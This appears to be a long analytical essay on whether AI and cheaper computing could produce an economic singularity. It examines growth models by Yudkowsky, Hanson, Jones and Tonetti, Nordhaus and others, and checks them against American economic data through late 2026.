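Yudkowsky therefore concludes that computer power becomes infinite four years after computers reach human ability. His arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on switching from calendar years to subjective ones, which assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time.

Suppose instead that thinking takes 90% of the original two years, and building and testing the new chips takes 10%, about 2.4 months. The thinking time shrinks towards nothing, but no doubling can take less than 2.4 months. Computer power would eventually grow about 32-fold a year, but it would never become infinite.

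Research might also get harder. Hanson replied in 1996 that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the subjective doubling time, and that "computer power does not equal smartness". In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) objected that hardware progress had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it, and asked whether anyone had figures.

Economists at Stanford and MIT later found that investment in semiconductor research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. This supports Hanson, because far more spending on research did not make the doubling any faster.

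But rising difficulty on that scale wouldn't stop Yudkowsky's series. Each of the roughly 21 doublings in the period took about 15% more research than the last. If computer researchers think twice as fast after each doubling, the next one still takes only 57% as long, and the series ends after 4.7 years instead of four. The figures weaken his argument more if they reflect diminishing returns to extra effort, but the record is consistent with both explanations. Slow physical steps are a more reliable objection, because they rule out infinity however clever the researchers are.

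The argument so far is about the world's total computing power, counting brains and machines together, and not about the economy. It was Hanson who introduced Yudkowsky's argument as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for "explosive economic growth". To reach a conclusion about growth, one must also assume that computing power turns into ability and that ability turns into output.

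Even the first of those conversions is hard to measure. A graph published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, shows that the best chess programs' ratings have risen in nearly a straight line since the 1980s, while computing power grew exponentially. In rating points, this looks like sharply diminishing returns. But every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Progress therefore looks either steady or explosive, depending on the unit. For economic output, prices settle which unit to use.

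As for the second conversion, unlimited computing doesn't produce unlimited output if people still have to do other necessary tasks. Yudkowsky could answer that machines able to do research could do those tasks too. That may be right, but it is an argument about machines replacing labour, and the doubling time of computer chips doesn't establish it.

Yudkowsky replied in 1998 that he had meant the four-year sum to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He saw no reason to think the doublings would go on forever, or that AI systems would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still expected a singularity soon, because he thought better minds and nanotechnology would matter more than speed.

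### Hanson's hint from computer hardware

Hanson makes a similar connection, though more cautiously. After forecasting a growth mode that doubles output in about two weeks, he admits it is hard to see how an economy could grow so fast. He then writes that it is "at least suggestive" that computer hardware has doubled every one to two years for decades.

The hint fits his theory, in which a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy. But hardware takes 26 to 52 times as long to double as the economy would in a two-week mode. If the whole economy grew as fast as hardware, its growth would speed up by a factor of 8 to 15, much less than in either past transition.

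Another mistake is to confuse growth in computing per dollar with growth in the computer sector. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every one to two years, but a sector must grow in total value to take over the economy. Spending on computers has never doubled that fast for long enough for the sector to do so.

Hanson's caveats address most of this. He expects most fast processes to slow down, and he allows that growth may already be close to physical limits. He also says that computers would have to substitute for most human labour, a condition that Kurzweil's growth forecast lacks. In an earlier formal model that he built on that assumption, the economy's doubling time fell to a year or less. The case for faster growth depends mainly on this condition, and the record of hardware adds little to it.

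### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The same step appears in recent forecasts. FAI's January 2026 review of Kurzweil's economics quotes Elon Musk's prediction that "double-digit economic growth is coming within 12 to 18 months" and that triple-digit growth is possible in about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon guessed that American growth would exceed 5% in 2027.

Musk's first deadline is close, and American growth is still far below 10% a year. His longer window runs to the middle of 2027, so the forecast could still come true. Supporting it would require an explanation of how AI raises output across the whole economy, which progress in AI models does not provide. Even growth of 100% a year would be a smaller speed-up than either of Hanson's past transitions.

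FAI breaks Kurzweil's reasoning into three claims: productivity determines income, technical improvement determines productivity, and an AI system that can improve itself will speed up technical improvement. FAI considers the connection between particular technologies and productivity the weakest, since new technologies often reduce productivity at first and can also reduce how much people work. It cites research by Aguiar and colleagues which suggests that better video games led young men to work less. Such a technology can improve quickly and please its users while lowering measured output.

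The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes a more basic objection. He thinks AI is more likely to be what keeps ordinary growth going, as Jones suggests earlier inventions did. Optimists tend to assume that this growth would continue without AI and that AI will add to it. Karpathy's forecast is less convincing for machines that can do most jobs, because no earlier invention could do that.

In recent work, Coey, Jones and Tonetti discuss the economy's bottlenecks, which Kurzweil and Kling left out. Coey is more optimistic than Jones and Tonetti about AI's ability to relieve them.

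### The separate errors

These arguments make several different mistakes, and correcting one leaves the others in place:

- Kurzweil and Kling treat a count of innovations as a growth rate, which works only if the average innovation always adds the same percentage to output.
- Hanson's hint uses a ratio, computing per dollar, where his theory needs a total.
- The four-year sum leaves out every step in research that faster thinking can't shorten.
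- People who use that sum to predict economic growth also treat computing power as ability, and ability as output.
- Kurzweil took a few good years in the late 1990s for the start of a permanent acceleration.
- Modis, like Kurzweil, assumes that an economy must follow the same curve as a technology.
- Forecasters who add AI's contribution to the usual 2% forget that earlier technologies produced the 2%.

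## When would a fast sector set the pace for the whole economy?

A fast sector would set the pace for the whole economy if its machines could do nearly all the work that people now do, including research. A cheaper product from one small sector wouldn't be enough. Economists who model the question largely agree on this but disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last tasks.

### Machines that replace labour

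Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that human time and attention are the one permanent shortage in every sector. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and he thinks much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, since company profits largely reflect entrepreneurs' earlier work. Cheap machine labour would therefore affect far more of the economy than cheap energy or cheap manufacturing.

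Machines have been replacing labour for centuries, though, without starting a new growth mode. To explain this, Hanson pictures all tasks as a landscape, with the tasks that people do best on the high ground and machines as a rising sea. When machines take over tasks along the shore, they hurt the people who did them but make the remaining human tasks more valuable, and so far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. In the 1920s, for example, mass-produced cars lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the wages of machinists and car designers.

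A fast sector would set the pace for the whole economy if a small further improvement let machines do a huge range of jobs at once. Hanson expected this from computer copies of human brains, because their abilities would resemble ours on most tasks. AI developers have taken a different route, but his argument applies to any machines that can do most important mental work as well as people can.

He gives three reasons growth would then speed up. Factories can build machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. Demand for computers would also grow, so more people would work on improving them.

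The second reason matters most here because it would tie the whole economy to the speed of computing. But as with cheap software, if labour becomes very cheap, other inputs become the bottleneck.

Suppose machine labour were free and unlimited, while buildings, vehicles and power stations were no better than they are now. This other capital would be the only scarce input, and output would grow as fast as people could add to it:

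growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti use typical values of 20% for the investment rate, 0.4 for yearly output per unit of capital and 5% for depreciation, which give growth of 3% a year. Free labour would raise output per unit of capital by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, for which they cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7. The table applies the formula for unlimited software to labour, using labour's share of two-thirds.

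| Elasticity | One-off rise in output | Growth afterwards, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6-fold | 8% | 9 years |
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 19% | 3.6 years |
| 0.7 | 13-fold | 99% | 8 months |

Growth of 19% a year would be about six times the present rate, and even the bottom row is only a 33-fold speed-up. Both are well short of the 60-fold jump in the smaller of Hanson's past transitions. The final growth rate doesn't depend on how fast computing improves in any of these cases, because labour is already free. Better chips would only bring the economy to that rate sooner.

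The economy would grow faster still only if people invested more or the machine workers also improved the other capital. If capital became 2% more productive each year, growth in the middle row would start at 21% and reach about 45% after 35 years. It would keep rising, because each improvement makes every later investment more productive. So turning a large speed-up into a growth mode like the ones Hanson describes requires his third reason, faster innovation.

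In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this increase, but might not cause it on its own.

### Machines that do research

Whether research can cause explosive growth depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the main example from Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, machines do all the research while people still make the goods:

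dA/dt = K × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas and K is capital. As in the discussion of Kurzweil's model, φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce new knowledge. New ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. If φ is above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

That value is optimistic. Jones and Tonetti take φ to be −2, from earlier estimates of how much harder research has become. At that value, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. A 1% improvement in ideas eventually raises output and the number of research machines by 1%, but the extra machines improve ideas by only a further third of a per cent. The feedback therefore dies out, even though machines do all the research. This is one reason automating research might not be enough while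 people still make the goods.

Partial automation has weaker effects when tasks are complements. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over some research tasks only once, output usually rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate. The growth rate stays higher only if machines keep taking over new tasks. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers.

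In their model of goods production, an economy could be almost entirely automated and still be in its old growth mode. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at around a third. Labour still earns most of the income because the few tasks left to people become so expensive relative to everything else.

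There is an important exception. If the elasticity between tasks is exactly 1, growth can become explosive without full automation. The condition is:

η/(1 − a) × b/(1 − φ) > 1

In this condition, a is the automated share of goods production, b is the automated share of research, and η (eta) is the percentage by which 1% more ideas raises output. If a, b and φ are all one-half, η only has to exceed one-half. If φ is −2 and η is 1, machines must do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both production and research. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the required share rises to 100%, so the last quarter of tasks can hold back the whole economy.

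### Why machines had to keep taking over new tasks

Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how much past growth depended on automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper:

output of a task = machine productivity × machines + human productivity × people

When a firm switches from workers to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. By one estimate, machine productivity on a given task in American business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than human productivity since 1950. At that rate, an invoicing machine that initially cost as much as a clerk would be about twice as good value as the clerk after 20 years.

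The growth of total factor productivity then has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' advantage

The baseline, which covers people's own improvement and everything else, such as new kinds of goods, is about −0.1% a year. Capital's average share was 35%, so machines added 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.3 points. The two sum to the actual growth of roughly 1.2% a year.

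This is the source of the finding that 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had automated nothing new after 1950. Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If they had stayed at a third, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero. Instead, that share rose to 42% because machines kept taking over tasks that were still expensive.

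The mechanism is convincing, but the 87% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57% if the elasticity between tasks is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. ChatGPT's estimates of automation matter even more. If tasks moved to machines at half the estimated rate, the minimum advantage of machines would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case, but their formula would put the minimum loss at only about 3%, though the true loss could be larger.

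### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model. New ideas make machines much more productive but raise people's productivity by only 0.5% a year. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which yields more output and more ideas.

The slow simulation assumes that machines keep improving as they have in American business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

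The fast simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. But the simulated economy already grows by 4.2% a year at the start, about twice as fast as the real one, so the date for infinite income assumes a large speed-up has already happened.

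The numbers are preliminary and have changed with each version. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 in their baseline simulation at 19%. Growth is slightly faster in the slides Jones presented in May than in the March paper, at 2.6% rather than 2.5% in the slow simulation. In the fast simulation, labeled "Moore's Law Everywhere" in the slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they could never do 5% of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, even infinite productivity in the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines could do every task, growth would explode. In the slow simulation, however, income follows almost the same path for the next 75 years in either case.

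An intermediate version, in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, shows how close the slow simulation is to an explosion. The strength of the feedback is roughly:

feedback = (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth rate of output

Growth is explosive when the feedback is above 1. The feedback depends on the automation rate, which is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and on σ, the elasticity between tasks. For American business, the feedback is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or just under 1, and the full model gives 0.95. For the computer industry, where the automation rate is about 4%, the feedback is about 2.

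An automation rate of 1.75% instead of 1.7% would raise this rough measure to 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are much less precise than that. The January calibration was above the threshold and the March one is below it, so we can't tell from this exercise whether past trends eventually lead to an explosion. A more stable result is that the acceleration would be slow for decades on either side of the threshold, provided automation continued at roughly its past pace.

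Even below the threshold, growth would slowly approach a high rate. With a feedback of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, the long-run rate is 0.95 × 1% / 0.05, or 19% a year. This rate is proportional to population growth, so it would be only 1.9% if the population grew by 0.1% a year.

### Will automation stay that slow?

Coey questions whether the relationships behind these simulations will survive advances in AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas depend on research spending and on existing ideas in the following way:

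new ideas = constant × spending^λ × existing ideas^φ

They set λ (lambda) at 1 and φ at −2. Coey suggests that AI could raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, and raise λ by helping them choose better experiments.

Modest changes would be enough to alter the long-run result. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, the feedback in the slow simulation would go from 0.95 to about 1.4. Raising λ by a tenth instead would lift it to just above 1. Growth wouldn't necessarily become fast soon, since even with a feedback of 2, income in the fast simulation takes about 40 years to become infinite.

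Coey's more serious objection for the near term is that the model has only a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that mainly speeds up AI research.

The blog Bayesian Investor challenged the pace of automation more directly in July 2026, after a talk by Jones. It forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably do for several decades, including running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night. The blog expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

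One argument for this is that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect AI systems that can apply what they learn to many tasks. This is a fair point, because a trend from tractors, spreadsheets and welding robots may be a poor guide to a machine that can learn most jobs. Another argument rests on a chart by the AI research group METR showing that the length of tasks AI can complete has risen quickly. This is weaker evidence for robots, because the blogger has to assume progress in mental tasks will carry over to physical ones. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race run by DARPA, the American military research agency.

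The elasticity between tasks, which is 0.2 in the version the post discusses, would matter less once people are no longer the weak links, but it would still apply to whatever was scarce next. Bayesian Investor also argues that it will stop mattering at that point, yet expects energy to become a limit. Suppose energy takes 5% of spending, its supply grows by 10% a year, and everything else grows by 30%. At an elasticity of 0.5, energy would take half of all spending after about 15 years, and total growth would have fallen to 20%. Such a bottleneck would still allow a decade or more of very fast growth, so the forecast depends mostly on the robots.

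### Research that speeds up other research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors rather than a single stock of ideas, so it can include how progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

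A made-up example with two fields shows how feedbacks can combine. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% through better research tools, that 0.8% leads to another 0.64%, and so on. These gains add up to 5% (1/(1 − 0.8)), and then progress stops. In hardware, the same process turns a 1% improvement into 2%, so neither field can sustain an explosion alone.

Now suppose each 1% improvement in software improves hardware by 0.3%, and each 1% improvement in hardware improves software by 0.4%. The 5% gain in software improves hardware by 1.5%, which grows to 3%. That improves software by 1.2%, more than the 1% that started the process. Each round is bigger than the last, so growth is explosive. If each 1% improvement in hardware improved software by only 0.3%, the initial 1% would lead to a further software gain of only 0.9%, and the process would die out.

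In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, project 2.5% growth for 2075. Much of the difference arises because Jones and Tonetti extend the past 70 years' pace of automation across all tasks, whereas Davidson and colleagues start with complete automation of one field that is especially useful to others.

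The two models agree more about weak links than these dates suggest. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones writes that faster growth requires machines to take over "the vast majority of the weak links". In both models the speed of automation decides the outcome, and neither can determine that speed in advance. I find the six-year figure less persuasive as a forecast, because it takes the hardest step in software research as given, but it is good evidence that a small sector can matter. Software is about 2% of the economy, and unlimited amounts of today's software would add little to output, but software that improved research everywhere could add a great deal.

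### From a new paradigm to a new growth mode

Four conditions distinguish a change of growth mode from a change of technological paradigm. The table compares computing's record with each condition, using the estimates above of how many tasks machines do.

| Condition | What limits growth without it | Computing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace labour instead of only helping people work | The supply of human time | Computers have replaced people in many tasks, but labour still earns most income |
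| They do so in most of the economy | The sector's share, which can shrink as its product gets cheaper | Most industries use computers, yet the owners' share of income has fallen since 2000 |
| The improvement spreads to research in other fields | The rate at which people can add buildings, energy and equipment | Computers have helped researchers, but growth has stayed near 2% a year |
| No essential task or input lags far behind | The slowest essential task or input | People still did about a fifth of business tasks in 2023 |

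Free labour could raise the growth rate severalfold without any improvement in research, as the earlier calculation shows. A speed-up as large as Hanson's past transitions would almost certainly need research to improve as well, because people would otherwise have to build the new economy from today's kinds of equipment.

The last condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Growth might be very fast until energy or land became scarce, then slow down. To enter a new growth mode, the economy would have to keep finding ways around such limits while it doubled many times.

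A successor to the integrated circuit could help to meet these conditions by making capable machines affordable in jobs where people are still cheaper, but cheaper computing alone would not meet any of them. The successor's effect on growth would then depend on what the machines could do, and only indirectly on the price of computing.

Computing paradigms could matter more after that. If machines did nearly all production and research, faster chips would mean more researchers in every field, including those working on energy, construction and the next generation of chips. A new paradigm could then raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which no computing paradigm has done so far.

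## Would the figures show such a change, and do they show it now?

A change as large as a new growth mode would show up in GDP within a year or two of taking hold, and the figures up to December 2026 don't show one. American growth is strong but within its usual range. An early warning is much harder to get, because the figures that might move first also move for other reasons.

### A model of computers replacing labour

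Nordhaus, who traced the cost of a calculation back to 1850, also worked out what economic statistics should look like before a singularity. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, divides the economy's inputs into information capital, which improves quickly, and everything else, which he groups together as labour. Output then grows as follows:

output growth = c × (h + k) + (1 − c) × n

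Here c is capital's share of income, h is the rate at which capital improves, k is the growth of the capital stock and n is the growth of labour. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, capital's share shrinks towards zero and output per worker eventually stops growing. If the elasticity is exactly 1, capital's share stays constant and growth eventually becomes constant too.

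If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Better capital raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more capital, which is itself improving. Growth then has no upper limit, even though h never changes.

In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. The growth rate rises above the top of his chart after about 70 years. The table shows what the same equations give if capital starts with a third of income and the economy starts on a steady path. The rates are continuously compounded.

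| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% |
| 20 | 48% | 8% |
| 40 | 65% | 13% |
| 54 | 77% | 20% |
| 70 | 91% | 42% |

Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year, and finds that growth passes this rate at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Wages also grow rapidly in his simulation, by 200% a year in year 80, even as workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. The labour share can therefore fall while pay rises.

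The simulation starts with growth of 5% because it applies the 10% improvement to a third of the economy. Computers earn only about 3% of American business income. Starting from that share, with all other inputs constant, the economy would need about 120 years to reach the conditions in the first row of the table.

Nordhaus also considers consumers, who could speed up growth by spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. Total growth would then rise towards the growth rate of those goods, but no further. In American data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, the goods with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose share slightly, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the share spent on information goods and services rose while their prices fell.

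### The six tests

Nordhaus drew six tests from the model and applied them to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Prediction | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, with no reliable way to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
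| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is not due until about 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | It fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, mostly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
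| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | No broad speed-up | Negative |

The last test checks for mismeasurement. If statisticians missed improvements in computers, firms that use computers would seem to get more output from the same equipment, so their measured productivity would rise.

The list of tests changed between versions. According to a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the 2015 working paper had tests for cheaper capital and faster wage growth. The 2017 revision replaced these with the tests for elasticity and mismeasurement. The published article, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), keeps the revised list. Nordhaus calls the negative conclusion tentative but says that the tests "can give early warning signs". This is a stronger claim than in the 2017 draft, where he hoped for "a running scoreboard".

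In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson wrote that four of the 2015 version's six predictions had the wrong sign, and that the other two implied a wait of a century or more. The model's central assumption also looked doubtful, because the best estimates put the elasticity below 1. But he pointed out that many other models of a singularity are possible, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fitted the data better.

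Failing the test on capital and output does not count for much, because the prediction behind it is shaky. In Nordhaus's own equations, capital rises relative to output if statisticians adjust capital for quality, but falls if they measure it by what it cost. Official figures adjust only partly for quality.

The positive result for capital's share is also weaker than it looks. Capital's share rose after 2000 while computers' own share of income was falling, so the income that computers earned can't explain the rise. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement problems may account for much of it.

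### The same tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* repeats the tests for productivity, capital's share and information capital, and adds others for measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 the lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

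The lab compares each indicator with a range centred on its trend level in 2010, so an indicator that has simply kept rising can reach the top rating, "strong", without any recent change. The lab chose this method because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. Both strong ratings, for capital's share and for software and research as a share of business assets, went to indicators continuing old upward trends. The indicators for output and productivity, where a new growth mode would have to appear, were all neutral.

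Later data do little to change this. American output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is almost exactly its average since 1947. Growth in that quarter alone was 3.6% at an annualised rate, meaning the growth if that pace continued for a full year, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the previous quarter was only 1.4%.

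Some economists saw a take-off in the 2025 figures. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average for the previous decade. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing at a healthy pace. Producing that output with fewer workers than first estimated means productivity was higher, but doesn't show that AI caused it.

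AI use was probably still too limited to explain most of the gain. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made those additional hours a third more productive, it would have raised output per hour by about 0.5%. The calculation leaves out machines that work without a person, and people use AI more now, so it is of little use for judging late 2026.

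The most striking figure is workers' share of income. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). If the rest of 2026 is similar, the full-year share will also be below half.

A low labour share could mean that machines are replacing labour, but it could also mean that companies have gained more power to raise prices or that more income comes from property. The other 50.4% isn't all profit, since it includes the earnings of self-employed people, taxes on production and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Computers wear out or become obsolete quickly, so a boom in computing can raise replacement costs before it makes anyone richer. A low labour share would be much stronger evidence if productivity growth also rose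 and stayed higher.

### The AI sector's own pace

American GDP grew at an annualised 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios (November 2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The government revised its first estimate upward, reflecting consumer spending and investment in AI.

An investment boom raises GDP as soon as firms start building, whether or not the new equipment proves useful. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025 and cite forecasts that it will roughly double in 2026. The extra $380 billion is about 1.2% of the roughly $31 trillion American economy. If all of it went on American goods and labour that would otherwise have been idle, it would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth for the year. The actual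 effect is smaller, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP.

If spending then stayed at the higher level in 2027, it would add nothing further to growth, even if firms installed as many chips as in 2026. For growth to continue, the chips would have to help produce more of everything else. So productivity outside the AI sector is a better sign of a new growth mode than GDP during a construction boom.

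Computing capacity is growing far faster than the economy. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (October 2026) found that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even if the American economy kept growing at 4.3% a year, it would take more than 16 years to double. In that time, quarterly chip capacity would double about 22 times at its current pace, a roughly four-million-fold increase.

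That contrast shows how fast the sector is growing, but not how much it contributes, which depends on its share of total costs. This share shows some signs of rising. The Stanford lab finds that information equipment has recovered as a share of all business equipment, but only to its early-2000s level.

### What could one quarter prove?

To estimate how unusual a fast quarter would be, the Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to American data from late 2020 to 2025. The model predicts each quarter's growth from the previous two. The foundation used it to calculate a range that should contain each quarter's growth 99% of the time if the usual trend continues through 2027.

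Annualised growth of 5% in one quarter is within the range, so it would be almost no evidence of a new mode. The third quarter's 4.3% is even less unusual. A quarter at 10% would be far outside the range and would be strong evidence that the usual trend no longer held.

A 10% quarter still wouldn't show why growth had risen. In the third quarter of 2020 the economy grew at an annualised rate of more than 30% as it reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns, though no new growth mode had begun. FAI left out the earlier part of that year to avoid distorting the model, and it lists recovery from an epidemic, a war or a financial crisis as other possible causes of a 10% quarter.

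The range also comes from only about twenty quarters of data, so its edges are uncertain. There is roughly a 9% chance that at least one of the nine quarters FAI forecast would fall just outside the range by luck. A result near the edge would therefore deserve less attention than one at 10%.

### How long would it take to be sure?

The time needed depends on how big the change is. Suppose growth normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year. The average over several years is then clearly above the old one, by two standard errors, after roughly this long:

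years needed = (3 / rise in growth in percentage points)²

A rise in growth from 2% to 3% would take nine years to detect, and a rise from 2% to 4% would take a little over two years. A rise from 2% to 10% should be obvious from the first one or two quarterly figures. These times account only for random variation, and even a real speed-up can end, as the American one did after 2004.

Before calling the change a new growth mode, we would also need to see the whole world economy, not just the United States during a boom, grow at the new rate for several doublings. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, output would double every 3.8 years, so three doublings would take 11 years. That rate would still be far short of a 60-fold speed-up, the smaller of Hanson's two past jumps. At 60 times the present pace, world product would double in under five months, and three doublings would take 14 months.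 We could confirm such a change quickly from GDP figures, but only after it was well under way.

Whether any figures could show the change in advance depends on how gradual it is. In Nordhaus's model, capital's share rises for decades before growth reaches 20%, which leaves plenty of time to notice. In Hanson's scenario for the 2040s, growth first rises, from 4% to 4.24%, only six years before the explosion. By the formula above, detecting that first rise would take more than 150 years of data.

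A commenter in a forum discussion also titled *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* argues that past economic data could never reveal a coming singularity, because the effects begin only once AI passes some level of ability. This is a good objection to extending old trends for a century. The elasticity in Nordhaus's model is constant, but machines that can do many more jobs would raise it. If it rose from below 1 to above 1, information capital's share could fall for years and then start to rise, so extending the earlier trend would wrongly predict a continued fall.

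Some signs of such a change would be visible beforehand, so the objection goes too far if it means there would be none. Firms would have to build the chips, power stations and robots before those could transform output, and investors would try to profit from what they saw coming. Wachter and Wachter use this idea to infer, from technology firms' investment, the productivity boom that would justify it. Their method measures firms' expectations, which can be wrong.

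Interest rates could also rise early, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and borrowers have to offer them more interest. In July 2026 the Stanford lab rated real interest rates as mild evidence of a transformation, although another version of its tracker rates them as neutral. Both versions describe the rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, and heavy government borrowing could also have raised them.

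The most direct advance test is whether machines can make more machines without people. The Stanford lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital, including at every supplier along the chain. If the figure for electronics reached 100%, none of the price would pay for labour, and the industry could expand without more workers. High profits at chip makers could also raise the figure, so the cause of any rise would need checking. As of mid-2026, the figure for electronics was flat or slightly falling.
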